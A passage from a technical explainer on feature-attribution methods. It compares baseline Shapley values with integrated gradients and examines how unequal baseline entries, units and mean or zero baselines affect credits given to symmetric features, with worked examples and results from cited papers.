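For the product x₁·x₂ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, b), where b lies between 0 and 1, the credits are (1 + b)/2 and (1 − b)/2. They sum to 1 for every b, because the baseline's output is always 0. As b rises to 1, the credit of feature 2 falls to 0, and checking the total would not reveal this.

The baseline (1, 0) is the mirror image of this limiting case. Feature 1 is now 1 in both the input and the baseline. The coalition values are v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 0, v({2}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 1. Feature 1 adds 0 whether it switches first or second, so it receives 0 and feature 2 receives 1. Sarpong and Commey use the same model and baseline as a running example for integrated gradients, which also give 0 and 1. They regard this split and the ½ each from a baseline of zeros as equally valid, since each makes a different comparison.

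The argument for feature 1 extends to every model. Suppose xᵢ = x′ᵢ, and take any coalition S without i. The mixed inputs for S and S ∪ {i} could differ only in feature i, but xᵢ = x′ᵢ, so they are identical and v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S). Every marginal contribution of i is therefore 0, and so is its credit.

A feature close to its baseline value receives little credit if the model is not too steep. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit change in feature i, the feature's credit is at most L·|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| in absolute value, because each marginal contribution compares two points that differ only in that feature, by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) use similar reasoning in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* to justify including zero credit at the baseline value in a monotonicity axiom. They argue that if the model's derivative in feature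 i always lies between c and d, the credit per unit of change should too, so the credit must approach 0 as xᵢ approaches x′ᵢ.

This property resembles Lundberg and Lee's missingness, but the notation in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) makes the two easy to confuse. They use x′ for a vector of zeros and ones that records which features are present. A feature that equals its baseline value can still count as present, in which case its credit is 0 because of the Shapley formula, not missingness.

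A feature can receive zero credit even when the model uses it. In the product example, setting feature 1 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives another example, in which a linear model of height, weight and gender is applied to a man with a baseline of zeros. If the data record men as 0, the baseline is also male, so gender receives no credit and a reader could easily conclude that being male made no difference. If the data record men as 1, the baseline is female and gender receives −10, even though the model and the man are the same.

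A baseline of zeros gives no credit to any feature whose input value is 0. On black-and-white images, an all-black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, even if the model uses them to recognise a shape. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) calls this the "zero-baseline insensitivity problem". One remedy it mentions is the maximum distance baseline, which is as far from the input as possible.

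### What fails and what still holds

The earlier proof of equal credit fails at one step, where it swaps the first two values of (a, x′ⱼ, r) to get (x′ᵢ, a, r). This step requires x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ. Without that equality, removing i and removing j can leave different outputs, so Gevaert and Saeys's condition may not hold.

However, no axiom fails. The symmetry axiom for models applies only when the baseline entries are equal, so here it allows credits of 0.75 and 0.25 for x₁·x₂ as well as credits of ½ each.

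Symmetry of the game also holds, since the two features are not interchangeable when {1} is worth 0.5 and {2} is worth 0. Efficiency holds for every value function. With baseline (0, 0.5), for example, the credits for x₁ + x₂ sum to 1.5, the difference between the outputs 2 and 0.5. Dummy and linearity do not require equal baseline entries.

Anonymity is the form of symmetry that still applies in this case. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call it "strong symmetry-preserving" and present it as an extension of the usual axiom to features whose values or baseline entries differ. They do not prove that baseline Shapley satisfies it, but the proof is short.

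Let f be symmetric in i and j. Write x* and x′* for the input and the baseline after swapping entries i and j in each, and v* for the value function they produce. For any coalition S, let S* be the same coalition with the names i and j exchanged, so that {i, k} becomes {j, k} and a coalition with both or neither stays as it is. The mixed input for S* in the new problem is the mixed input for S in the old one with entries i and j swapped. Since f has the same output at both points,

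v*(S*) = v(S).

Now take a coalition S without i. Then S* does not contain j, and

v*(S* ∪ {j}) − v*(S*) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

So j adds the same amount to S* in the new problem as i adds to S in the old one. S and S* have the same size, so they have the same Shapley weight. As S runs through all coalitions without i, S* runs through all coalitions without j exactly once. Summing the weighted contributions shows that φⱼ in the new problem equals φᵢ in the old one. The same argument with i and j exchanged shows that φᵢ in the new problem equals φⱼ in the old one.

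When the two input values are equal, swapping them changes nothing, so anonymity requires that swapping the two baseline entries also swaps the two credits. For x₁·x₂ with input (1, 1), baseline (0, 0.5) gives credits of 0.75 and 0.25, and baseline (0.5, 0) gives 0.25 and 0.75.

Anonymity requires the credits in two mirror-image problems to match after the features are swapped, but it doesn't determine the credits in either problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show this with a path method that follows the straight line from baseline to input, except in two cases. With baseline (1, 0) and input (2, 1), it changes feature 1 completely before changing feature 2. With baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 2), it changes feature 2 completely first. The method satisfies anonymity because the two exceptions mirror each other. For x₁·x₂, it gives features 1 and 2 credits of 0 and 2 in the first case, while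 baseline Shapley gives them 0.5 and 1.5.

### Is unequal credit a defect?

Researchers disagree about whether symmetric features with equal values should ever receive different credits. The central example in the dispute, from Sundararajan and Najmi, is the model x₁ + x₂ with input (2, 2). In the data, the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. Feature 1 equals 2 with probability p, and feature 2 equals 2 with probability q. Sundararajan and Najmi replace absent features with random draws from these data. For a sum, this gives the same credits as a single baseline containing the mean of each feature, (1 + p, 1 + q). The credits are 1 − p and 1 − q. If feature 1 equals 2 in 90% of the data and feature 2 does in only 10%, the credits are 0.1 and 0.9.

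Sundararajan and Najmi call this a violation of symmetry. They worry that someone who sees the credits may believe the model treats the two variables differently when it does not. Merrick and Taly similarly call the unequal credits in their hiring example unintuitive, and attribute them to the distribution of the data.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the same sum and see no problem. They think an attribution should explain why the output differs from its average, and a value farther from its own mean contributes more to that difference. A value of 2 is ordinary for feature 1 and rare for feature 2, so feature 2 should receive more credit. They add that we would say a feature exactly at its mean contributed nothing. They also point out that the game itself is not symmetric, so the Shapley symmetry axiom holds.

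Janzing and colleagues are right about the axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi's own version for a single baseline requires equal baseline entries, and elsewhere in their paper they say that symmetry for a distribution requires the distribution to be symmetric too. Neither condition is met when p and q differ. But Sundararajan and Najmi's worry about readers does not depend on the axiom. The model x₁ + x₂ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0.5) gives credits of 1 and 0.5, and so does x₁ + 0.5·x₂ with the same input and a baseline of zeros. The difference comes from the baseline in the first case and from the model in the second, and a reader cannot tell which from the credits alone.

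Equal credits can mislead in the same way. The model x₁ + 2·x₂ gives feature 2 twice the weight of feature 1, but with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0.5), each feature receives a credit of 1.

No method that satisfies efficiency, dummy and linearity can always give equal credit to symmetric features with equal input values, regardless of their baseline entries. For the model x₁ alone, feature 2 is a dummy and receives 0, so by efficiency feature 1 receives x₁ − x′₁. Likewise, for the model x₂ alone, feature 1 receives 0 and feature 2 receives x₂ − x′₂. By linearity, the credits for x₁ + x₂ are these two amounts, which differ when the input values are equal but the baseline entries are not. The symmetry axiom must therefore assume equal baseline entries, or it would contradict the other three axioms.

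Other models leave more freedom in how to assign credit. For x₁·x₂ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0.5), a method could give each feature ½ by always switching the feature with the lower baseline entry first and averaging over the orders when entries are tied. This method is efficient and anonymous, but its credits depend on the units of measurement, since a change of units can alter which entry is lower. It would also still give 1 and 0.5 for x₁ + x₂, so anyone who objects to unequal credit in general has to object to the baseline rather than the Shapley formula.

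### Credits as answers to a comparison

The case for accepting unequal credit depends on treating every explanation as a comparison. Merrick and Taly take this view despite their complaint about the hiring example. They cite an argument from cognitive psychology that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. To explain why grading software gave a student a B+, for example, they suggest comparing the student's work with submissions that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions.

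They apply the idea to a loan application that a model rejected with a predicted default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00 credit. Compared only with accepted applications, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. These credits are averages over many baselines, but they illustrate how a feature can appear irrelevant in one comparison and relevant in another.

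*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reaches the same conclusion through an experiment with integrated gradients. Explaining a neural network's forecast against two baselines produced different maps of the important variables, and neither map is wrong, according to the paper. It warns that a variable may appear important simply because it is the farthest from the chosen baseline.

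Sometimes the purpose of an explanation calls for unequal entries. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. The applicant could finish high school, but credit for age is no use because the applicant can't change it. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend a baseline that agrees with the input on every unchangeable feature, so that those features receive zero credit.

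Setting one feature's baseline to the applicant's own value can also change the credit that other features receive. Suppose a loan score is the product of points for age and points for education, and the applicant has 1 point for each. If the baseline is an accepted applicant with 3 points for each, the score is 1 instead of 9, and each feature receives −4. If we change the baseline's age points to the applicant's own value of 1, age receives 0 and education receives −2. The credit of education is halved because education matters less in this model when age points are low. The −2 is the useful number for the applicant, because raising education from 1 point to 3 at the same age would raise the score from 1 to 3.

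The same zero would be useless to a regulator who wants to know whether the score depends on age. The score depends on age as strongly as on education, but this baseline hides that by design. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that a free choice of baseline gives people the extra burden of selecting one and understanding how the explanation depends on it.

Giving zero credit to entries that equal their baseline values is also useful in medicine. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes comparing a patient's data with a counterfactual version without the disease. Ideally, the two differ only where there is pathology, so only those entries can receive credit. The paper studies integrated gradients, but its argument needs only the zero-credit property, which baseline Shapley also has. In practice, the counterfactuals are approximations produced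 by a generative model. In the paper's tests, attribution quality declined gradually as the baseline moved from the ideal counterfactual through these approximations to all zeros.

There is some reason to doubt that people read credits as comparisons. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of Shapley explanation, two of them with fixed baselines of zeros or means. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. No kind of explanation improved their objective performance over having none, but explanations made them more confident. The study recorded accuracy, speed, confidence and clarity, not what participants inferred about the model, so it is only indirect evidence that people misread unequal credits. It also suggests that people who misread them would not notice.

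Anyone with access to the model can check whether it is symmetric in two features with equal input values by swapping their baseline entries and recalculating the credits. If the model is symmetric in the two features, anonymity requires their credits to swap too. For x₁ + x₂ with input (1, 1), changing the baseline from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0) changes the credits from 1 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 1. For x₁ + 2·x₂, the same change takes the credits from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 2, so the model is not symmetric. Passing the check at one input does not prove symmetry, since the model may treat the features differently at other inputs. A baseline with equal entries gives a more direct test, because any difference between the credits must then come from the model.

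## Integrated gradients under equal and unequal baselines

Baseline Shapley uses only the model's outputs at mixed inputs, while integrated gradients uses the model's derivatives at points between the baseline and the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients for neural networks, adapting a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Like baseline Shapley, the method gives symmetric features equal credit when they have equal input values and equal baseline entries. When the baseline entries differ, the two methods can produce credit gaps of different sizes and can even differ on which feature gets more credit.

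### A straight path through the box

The baseline and the input are opposite corners of a box whose other corners are the mixed inputs. Baseline Shapley averages over the n! paths along the edges, while integrated gradients take the straight line, on which every feature has always covered the same fraction t of its change. The credit of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt,

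which is the change in the feature times the average derivative along the line.

The derivative at the input alone is not enough to assign credit correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature model that rises with slope 1 up to x = 1 and is flat afterwards. With baseline 0 and input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the derivative at the input is 0. Along the line from baseline to input, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the input's change of 2 gives the correct credit of 1.

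Efficiency follows from the chain rule. Along the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ over all features. Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives both the sum of the credits and f(x) − f(x′), so the two are equal.

Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the model must be differentiable at almost every point of the path, not just at almost every point of the box. The function max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives where x₁ = x₂, which is true everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Integrated gradients are therefore undefined here, even though the symmetry axiom applies and baseline Shapley gives each input ½.

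A neural network might compute this maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Software commonly treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0, which would give x₁ a credit of 0 and x₂ a credit of 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn study networks that replace ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus. The slope of softplus at 0 is ½ however closely the curve follows ReLU, so each feature here receives ½.

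### From edge paths to the straight line

Baseline Shapley becomes integrated gradients as each feature's change is split into smaller steps. The construction divides each change into k equal steps, treats all n·k steps as players in a game, and gives each feature the total credit of its steps. Each ordering of the steps traces a staircase path through the box. With k = 1, these paths are the edge paths of baseline Shapley.

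Suppose a step of feature i comes up after a fraction t of all the steps. In a random order, every position is equally likely, so t is spread evenly between 0 and 1. When k is large, about the same fraction t of each feature's steps have come earlier, so the staircase is close to the point x′ + t·(x − x′). The step changes the output by about (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/k times the partial derivative with respect to feature i at that point. Averaging over t and adding up the k steps gives the formula for integrated gradients, provided the derivatives are continuous.

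Take f = (x₁ + x₂)³ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0.5). The coalition values are v(∅) = 0.125, v({1}) = 3.375, v({2}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 8. Baseline Shapley therefore gives

- feature 1: ½·(3.25 + 7) = 5.125,
- feature 2: ½·(0.875 + 4.625) = 2.75.

On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ + x₂ equals 0.5 + 1.5t, so both derivatives are 3·(0.5 + 1.5t)², which averages 5.25. Feature 1 changes by 1 and receives 5.25, while feature 2 changes by 0.5 and receives 2.625. Both methods divide the same total, 8 − 0.125 = 7.875, unequally between the features.

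With k steps per feature, the credits are 5.25 − 1/(8k) and 2.625 + 1/(8k):

| Steps per feature | Different staircases | Credit of feature 1 | Credit of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline Shapley) | 2 | 5.125 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.1875 | 2.6875 |
| 4 | 70 | 5.21875 | 2.65625 |
| Limit (integrated gradients) | – | 5.25 | 2.625 |

The Shapley weights are also connected to the straight line from the baseline to the input that integrated gradients uses. Suppose we draw t uniformly between 0 and 1, then switch each feature other than i from its baseline value to its input value independently with probability t. This produces a particular coalition of s features with probability tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹, and averaging over t gives s! (n − s − 1)! / n!, the weight in the Shapley formula. Baseline Shapley therefore averages the effect of switching feature i over random corners of the box. For each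 t, the mean position of the other features is their position on the straight line, where integrated gradients takes the derivative.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, use the same integral to prove that the two methods agree for a product of features. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so averaging the corners before multiplying gives the same result as averaging them after. The methods no longer agree when a feature is squared. For x₁·x₂² with input (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, baseline Shapley gives ½ each and integrated gradients give ⅓ and ⅔. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the model x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂. They think an equal division is naive here and prefer the 100 to 1 split from integrated gradients.

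### Equal and unequal entries

Sundararajan and colleagues' symmetry axiom has the same premises as the one for baseline Shapley: a symmetric model, equal input values and equal baseline entries. Under these premises, features i and j share the same value c at each point on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Raising i by a small amount h gives the values (c + h, c), and raising j gives (c, c + h), with everything else unchanged. A symmetric model has the same output at both points, so its derivatives with respect to i and j are equal all along the line. The two features also change by the same amount between the baseline and the input, so they receive equal credit. For the cubed sum with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both give 4 and 4.

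If the baseline entries differ, so do the changes, and the derivatives may differ too. The next table compares the methods on six symmetric models, again with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0.5). The last two models are smooth versions of the earlier step functions, and they rise so steeply that the figures are almost exact.

| Model | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
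| x₁·x₂ | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | 5.25 and 2.625 | 5.125 and 2.75 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| steep rise from 0 to 1 at x₁ + x₂ = 1.6 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| steep rise from 0 to 1 at x₁ + x₂ = 1.4 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 1 and 0 |

When a model depends only on the sum of the features, its derivatives with respect to each feature are always equal, so integrated gradients divides the credit in proportion to each feature's change from its baseline. The ratio here is 2 to 1 wherever the steep rise occurs. Baseline Shapley depends on which corners of the box between the baseline and the input lie above the rise, so moving the rise can change its division from equal shares to all or nothing.

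For non-decreasing models, baseline Shapley gives the feature with the lower baseline entry at least as much credit as the other. Integrated gradients reverse this ranking for the maximum. Feature 2 starts with the larger value and stays larger until the two features meet at the input, so it determines the maximum along the whole line and receives all the credit, even though feature 1 changes twice as much.

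Integrated gradients satisfy anonymity because swapping two entries in both the input and the baseline swaps the same two entries at every point on the straight line between them. When two features have equal input values, swapping only their baseline entries is therefore still a valid way to check whether the model is symmetric in them.

### The 2017 uniqueness theorem

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies the symmetry axiom. A path method here uses a single path for each pair of input and baseline. They acknowledge that the claim would be false without this restriction, because baseline Shapley averages n! paths and also satisfies the axiom.

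Attribution along a path preserves symmetry only if two features with equal input values and equal baseline entries stay equal along the whole path. Consider the model x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas show that on any rising curve between these points, feature 1 receives the area under the curve and feature 2 the area above it. The curve x₂ = x₁² gives ⅓ and ⅔, so it violates symmetry. A curve that crosses the diagonal could still produce two equal areas, so the general proof chooses a stretch where one feature is larger than the other and constructs a symmetric model whose output changes only there. The two credits must then differ.

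But this argument covers only those pairs of features. When their input values or baseline entries differ, the axiom requires nothing, and the path is free to bend. Lerma and Lucas use this freedom to construct a counterexample for two features:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + t·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) − c·t·(1 − t)·sgn(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), with c = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x′₁ − x′₂)².

Here sgn is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. The constant c is zero exactly when the two features have equal input values and equal baseline values. In that case the path is straight and symmetry holds. Otherwise c is positive and the path can bend.

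For the cubed sum with baseline (0, 0.5), c is 0.25. Halfway along, the path passes through (0.4375, 0.6875) instead of (0.5, 0.75). Integrating the derivatives along this path gives credits of 5.1 and 2.775, which also sum to 7.875. This method differs from integrated gradients, but it never violates the symmetry axiom.

The sign factor keeps each feature moving in one direction only if c is no larger than the change in either feature, a condition Lerma and Lucas do not state. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), c is 4, and feature 1 falls to −0.5 at t = 0.25 before rising to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's path avoids this problem by raising t to the power (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², so features that change by different amounts move on different schedules. Its credits for the cubed sum are about 6.28 and 1.59.

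The theorem still fails if the symmetry axiom is strengthened to anonymity, because Lerma and Lucas's formula treats both features alike and so also satisfies anonymity.

### The repair with affine scale invariance

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn correct the theorem by adding another axiom, affine scale invariance. They prove that, among methods that use a single path on which no feature reverses direction, only integrated gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

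The proof changes the units so that the symmetry axiom applies. In the cubed-sum example, substituting u₁ = x₁ and u₂ = 2·x₂ − 1 moves the baseline to (0, 0) and keeps the input at (1, 1). The model becomes (u₁ + 0.5·u₂ + 0.5)³, which is no longer symmetric, but a path method uses the same path for every model, including those that are symmetric in u₁ and u₂. Satisfying the axiom on all of those symmetric models requires the path u₁ = u₂ = t. In the original units, this is x₁ = t and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5t, the straight line from the baseline to the input.

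The same conversion works for any number of features, as long as each feature's input differs from its baseline. A feature whose input equals its baseline stays constant, because no feature may reverse direction, so it receives no credit.

The proof therefore relies on a path that does not depend on the model. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) drop this condition to reduce noise in explanations of images. At each point, their method moves only the features whose derivatives are currently smallest. They prove that it satisfies symmetry and see no conflict with the uniqueness claim, because a particular model may allow other symmetric paths.

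But their method is not scale invariant. In the original units of the cubed sum, the two derivatives are always equal, so the features move together, and feature 1 receives 5.25 and feature 2 receives 2.625. In the units u₁ and u₂, the derivative for feature 2 is half as large, so feature 2 moves first and receives 0.875, and feature 1 receives the remaining 7.

The repaired theorem is not a reason to prefer integrated gradients to baseline Shapley, which satisfies both axioms but averages many paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove another uniqueness result that excludes baseline Shapley without assuming a path. It requires efficiency, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity means that if the model's derivative in feature i does not exceed its derivative in feature j anywhere in the box, then i cannot receive more credit per unit of change than j. The axiom also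 covers comparisons between two models.

Unlike the symmetry axiom, this axiom applies even when the baseline entries are unequal. The cubed sum has the same derivative with respect to both features everywhere, so both must receive equal credit per unit of change from the baseline. Integrated gradients gives both features 5.25 per unit. Baseline Shapley gives 5.125 per unit to feature 1 and 2.75/0.5 = 5.5 per unit to feature 2, so it violates the axiom.

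This requirement is reasonable for pixels, which share a unit. It is harder to justify for a loan model, where it would mean comparing credit per dollar of income with credit per year of age. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that any one attribution method is best.

### Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and colleagues also preferred the straight line for practical reasons. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so following a single order takes about 10,000 evaluations of the network, while integrated gradients need 20 to 300 gradient calculations in total. They suspected that mixed inputs could distort the credits, since some look nothing like the training data.

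*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) combines baseline Shapley and integrated gradients. The method puts the features in a random order and splits the order into groups of m. It then moves one group at a time from baseline to input values along a straight line, and uses integrated gradients to divide the change in output among the features in the group. Each feature's credit is its average over all orders. With m = 1 the method is baseline Shapley, and with m = n, where n is the number of features, it is integrated gradients.

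Schut and colleagues prove that the method satisfies eight axioms for every group size m:

- efficiency, dummy, linearity, symmetry and affine scale invariance, as defined earlier;
- implementation invariance, which requires equal credits for two networks that compute the same function;
- sensitivity, which requires non-zero credit for a feature if it alone differs between input and baseline and the outputs differ;
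- non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative credits if the output never falls on any path that takes each feature steadily from its baseline value to its input value.

The proof of symmetry pairs each order of the features with the same order after i and j are swapped. Under the axiom's premises, i receives the same credit in one order as j receives in the other, so their average credits over all orders are equal.

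For group sizes between the two extremes, features that the model ignores can change the credits of the others. In the cubed sum with m = 2, feature 1 receives 5.25. Adding a third feature that the model ignores lowers this to about 5.17, the average over the possible orders. Features 1 and 2 now move together in a third of the orders, and feature 1 receives 5.25. In another third, feature 1 moves last and receives 7, and in the rest it moves before feature 2 and receives 3.25. The dummy axiom allows this change because it only requires zero credit for the ignored feature itself.

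Averaging over all orders is impossible for images, so Schut and colleagues sample orders and evaluate the gradient at one random point for each group. These estimates are correct on average, but a finite sample can violate efficiency, sensitivity and symmetry. For (x₁ + x₂)² with input (1, 1), a baseline of zeros and m = 1, a single sample that changes x₁ before x₂, with the gradient taken halfway through each change, gives credits of 1 and 3 instead of 2 each. A practitioner could mistake this sampling error for the effect of an unequal baseline.

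They tested the estimates on 40 small images of clothing, using baseline Shapley with 10,000 sampled orders as the reference. With eight or more groups, the estimates were very close to the reference. With a single group, which amounts to integrated gradients, the squared error was more than 1.1 times the squared size of the reference, so a map of all zeros would have been closer. But Feng and colleagues found only modest differences between the two methods for neural networks trained on simulated tables with five or eight features. They recommend baseline Shapley mainly because it also works for decision trees. The choice of method probably matters more for images than for small tables.

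Grouping also makes each order much faster to compute. On a large image network, one order took 6,064 seconds with baseline Shapley and 0.28 seconds with eight groups. These times don't show how long each method takes to reach the same accuracy, and the networks for large photographs were too slow for a comparison with a nearly exact reference.

Schut and colleagues also ran a deletion test, which replaces pixels with baseline values, starting with the pixels that received the most credit, and records the average score of the predicted class (lower is better). With a baseline of zeros, their method scored 0.057, 0.014 and 0.023 on three networks, compared with 0.216, 0.060 and 0.118 for integrated gradients.

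The grouped method's better score on the deletion test depends heavily on using the same baseline for the credits and the test. When both used a black image, the grouped method scored 0.011 and integrated gradients scored 0.031, where lower is better. When the credits used black but the test replaced pixels with white, the grouped method scored 0.183 and integrated gradients scored 0.080. Matching baselines probably favor the grouped method because it calculates its credits from mixed inputs much like those in the deletion test.

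## Baselines set from feature means, the model or the input

A single baseline usually comes from a rule based on a constant, the training data, the model or the input itself. The equal-credit result for symmetric features with equal input values applies only when the rule also gives them equal baseline entries.

### Zeros, feature means and units

A vector of zeros always has equal entries, but preprocessing can give a black image unequal ones. If software rescales red, green and blue separately, black has a different value in each channel, although the values within a channel are still equal.

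Feature means usually differ, so using them as the baseline can give symmetric inputs unequal credit. For example, suppose f = x₁ + x₂, the input is (10, 10) and the feature means are 8 and 4. The coalition values are then v(∅) = 12, v({1}) = 14, v({2}) = 18 and v({1, 2}) = 20. In either order, feature 1 adds 2 and feature 2 adds 6, so these are their credits.

Standardising the features may seem to solve the problem. This means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the new features are u₁ = x₁ − 8 and u₂ = (x₂ − 4)/3. The input becomes (2, 2) and the baseline becomes (0, 0), so the input values are equal and so are the baseline entries. But substituting x₁ = u₁ + 8 and x₂ = 3·u₂ + 4 turns the model into

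12 + u₁ + 3·u₂,

which is no longer symmetric. The credits are still 2 and 6, as affine scale invariance requires.

Standardising has moved the asymmetry from the baseline into the function. The symmetry axiom for models does not apply in either set of units, because the baseline entries are unequal in the original units and the function is asymmetric in the standardised ones. When two credits are unequal, no such change of units can make all the axiom's conditions hold, because the credits would then be equal in the new units and therefore in the original ones.

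Whether two features have equal values also depends on their units. If the second feature's standard deviation were 2 instead of 3, the standardised input would be (2, 3).

A baseline of zeros also changes meaning when the features are standardised, because zeros then coincide with the feature means, as *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* points out. Adding a standardising step while keeping the baseline at zero changes the credits in the example from 10 and 10 to 2 and 6. Keeping the original comparison would require the baseline (−8, −4/3), whose unequal entries exactly offset the unequal weights in the new function.

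The gender example from Chen and colleagues shows an advantage of using means as the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, a man received a gender credit of 0 or −10, depending on whether the data recorded men as 0 or 1. With a mean baseline, the credit is the same under both codings, because switching the codes replaces x with 1 − x and changes the mean in the same way. For example, if half the people in the data are men, the mean is 0.5 and the credit is −5 under either coding.

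Chen and colleagues note that no person in the data has a gender value of 0.5. The mean makes even less sense for a feature with several unordered categories, such as a region coded from 1 to 5.

Zeros therefore give equal entries but depend on the units, while means follow the units but give unequal entries. No rule that ignores the model can have both advantages. Suppose a rule gives two features the baseline (b, b). If we add 1 to every value of feature 1, a rule that follows the units must give (b + 1, b), whose entries are unequal. A rule that uses the model could avoid this conflict, because the shift also makes a symmetric model asymmetric, so the two features no longer need equal entries.

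Tests do not show whether zeros or means are the better baseline. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared them on five datasets with two kinds of model. For one measure, they removed features in order of credit and recorded how quickly the model became uncertain; lower scores are better. Zeros scored 0.11 and means 0.19, but the standard errors were 0.08 and 0.13, so the difference could easily be noise. They also found that means performed poorly on measures of how stable the credit is under small changes to the input and how concentrated it is on a few features.

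### One mean for the whole input

Filling every absent entry with the same mean avoids unequal entries. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, discuss this option for neural operators, which are networks that map one physical field to another, such as today's temperatures to tomorrow's. The features are cells of a spatial grid, and the credits divide the prediction at one chosen point. The paper considers four fixed baselines:

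- zero in every cell;
- the per-sample mean, which is the average over the cells of the input being explained;
- the global mean, which is one average over the whole training set;
- the per-node mean, which is a separate training average for each location.

The first three baselines give all cells equal entries, but the per-node mean generally does not. In the exact solution of the heat equation, for example, the later temperature at a point is a weighted sum of the initial temperatures, with weights that depend only on the distance from the point. Two cells at the same distance are therefore symmetric. Suppose both have a temperature of 10 and a weight of 0.1. Each receives a credit of 1 with a baseline of zeros, but they would receive 0.2 and 0.6 if the baseline used per-node means of 8 and 4.

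With the per-sample mean as the baseline, a feature that the model ignores can change the credits of the other features. For f = x₁ + x₂ with an ignored third feature, the input (10, 10, 4) has a mean of 8, and the credits are 2, 2 and 0. If the third feature rises to 10, the mean rises to 10 and all three credits are 0. The dummy axiom still holds, because the ignored feature receives no credit in either case. The mean also requires all features to share a unit, which is reasonable for temperatures on a grid but not for a loan model with income and age.

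Stiller and colleagues compared zeros and the per-sample mean as baselines on two physical problems. In Darcy flow, fluid moves through a material whose permeability varies from place to place. In diffusion–sorption, a substance spreads through a material that partly absorbs it. They calculated reference credits for 30 test inputs at three points each, using 300,000 network evaluations per explanation.

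With 1,024 cells, the two sets of reference credits were essentially unrelated, with a median correlation of −0.24 for Darcy flow and −0.02 for diffusion–sorption. In the paper's illustrated Darcy example, a baseline of zeros gave most of the credit to cells close to the chosen point. A cell with zero permeability blocks flow, so these nearby cells control whether any fluid reaches the point. With the mean baseline, fluid could flow through absent cells, and the whole field contributed.

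Both baselines have equal entries everywhere, so the equal-credit result cannot explain the difference or help in choosing between them. The paper's faithfulness score cannot do so either. It measures how well the credits of the cells in a random coalition predict the model's output for that coalition. On Darcy flow, the credits from the paper's own method scored 0.950 with the zero baseline and 0.985 with the mean baseline. Each score uses the coalition values of its own baseline, so a high score shows only that the credits describe that baseline's game well.

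Stiller and colleagues recommend always reporting the baseline with the credits. They prefer a mean baseline where zero is not physically valid, as with permeability or density, and near boundaries where zero would violate the boundary condition.

### A baseline at the decision threshold

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* proposes a "neutral" baseline, where the model's output equals the decision threshold. A lender who rejects applicants with a predicted default risk above 0.5 would look for a baseline with an output of 0.5. The credits would sum to the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the threshold, because Shapley values satisfy the efficiency property.

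Many points usually have the required output. The paper narrows the choice by giving each feature an equally typical or extreme value for that feature. For a single-layer model, which passes a weighted sum of the features through a non-decreasing function, the procedure is:

1. Choose a number p between 0 and 1.
2. Set each feature with a positive weight to its p-quantile, the value below which a fraction p of the data lies.
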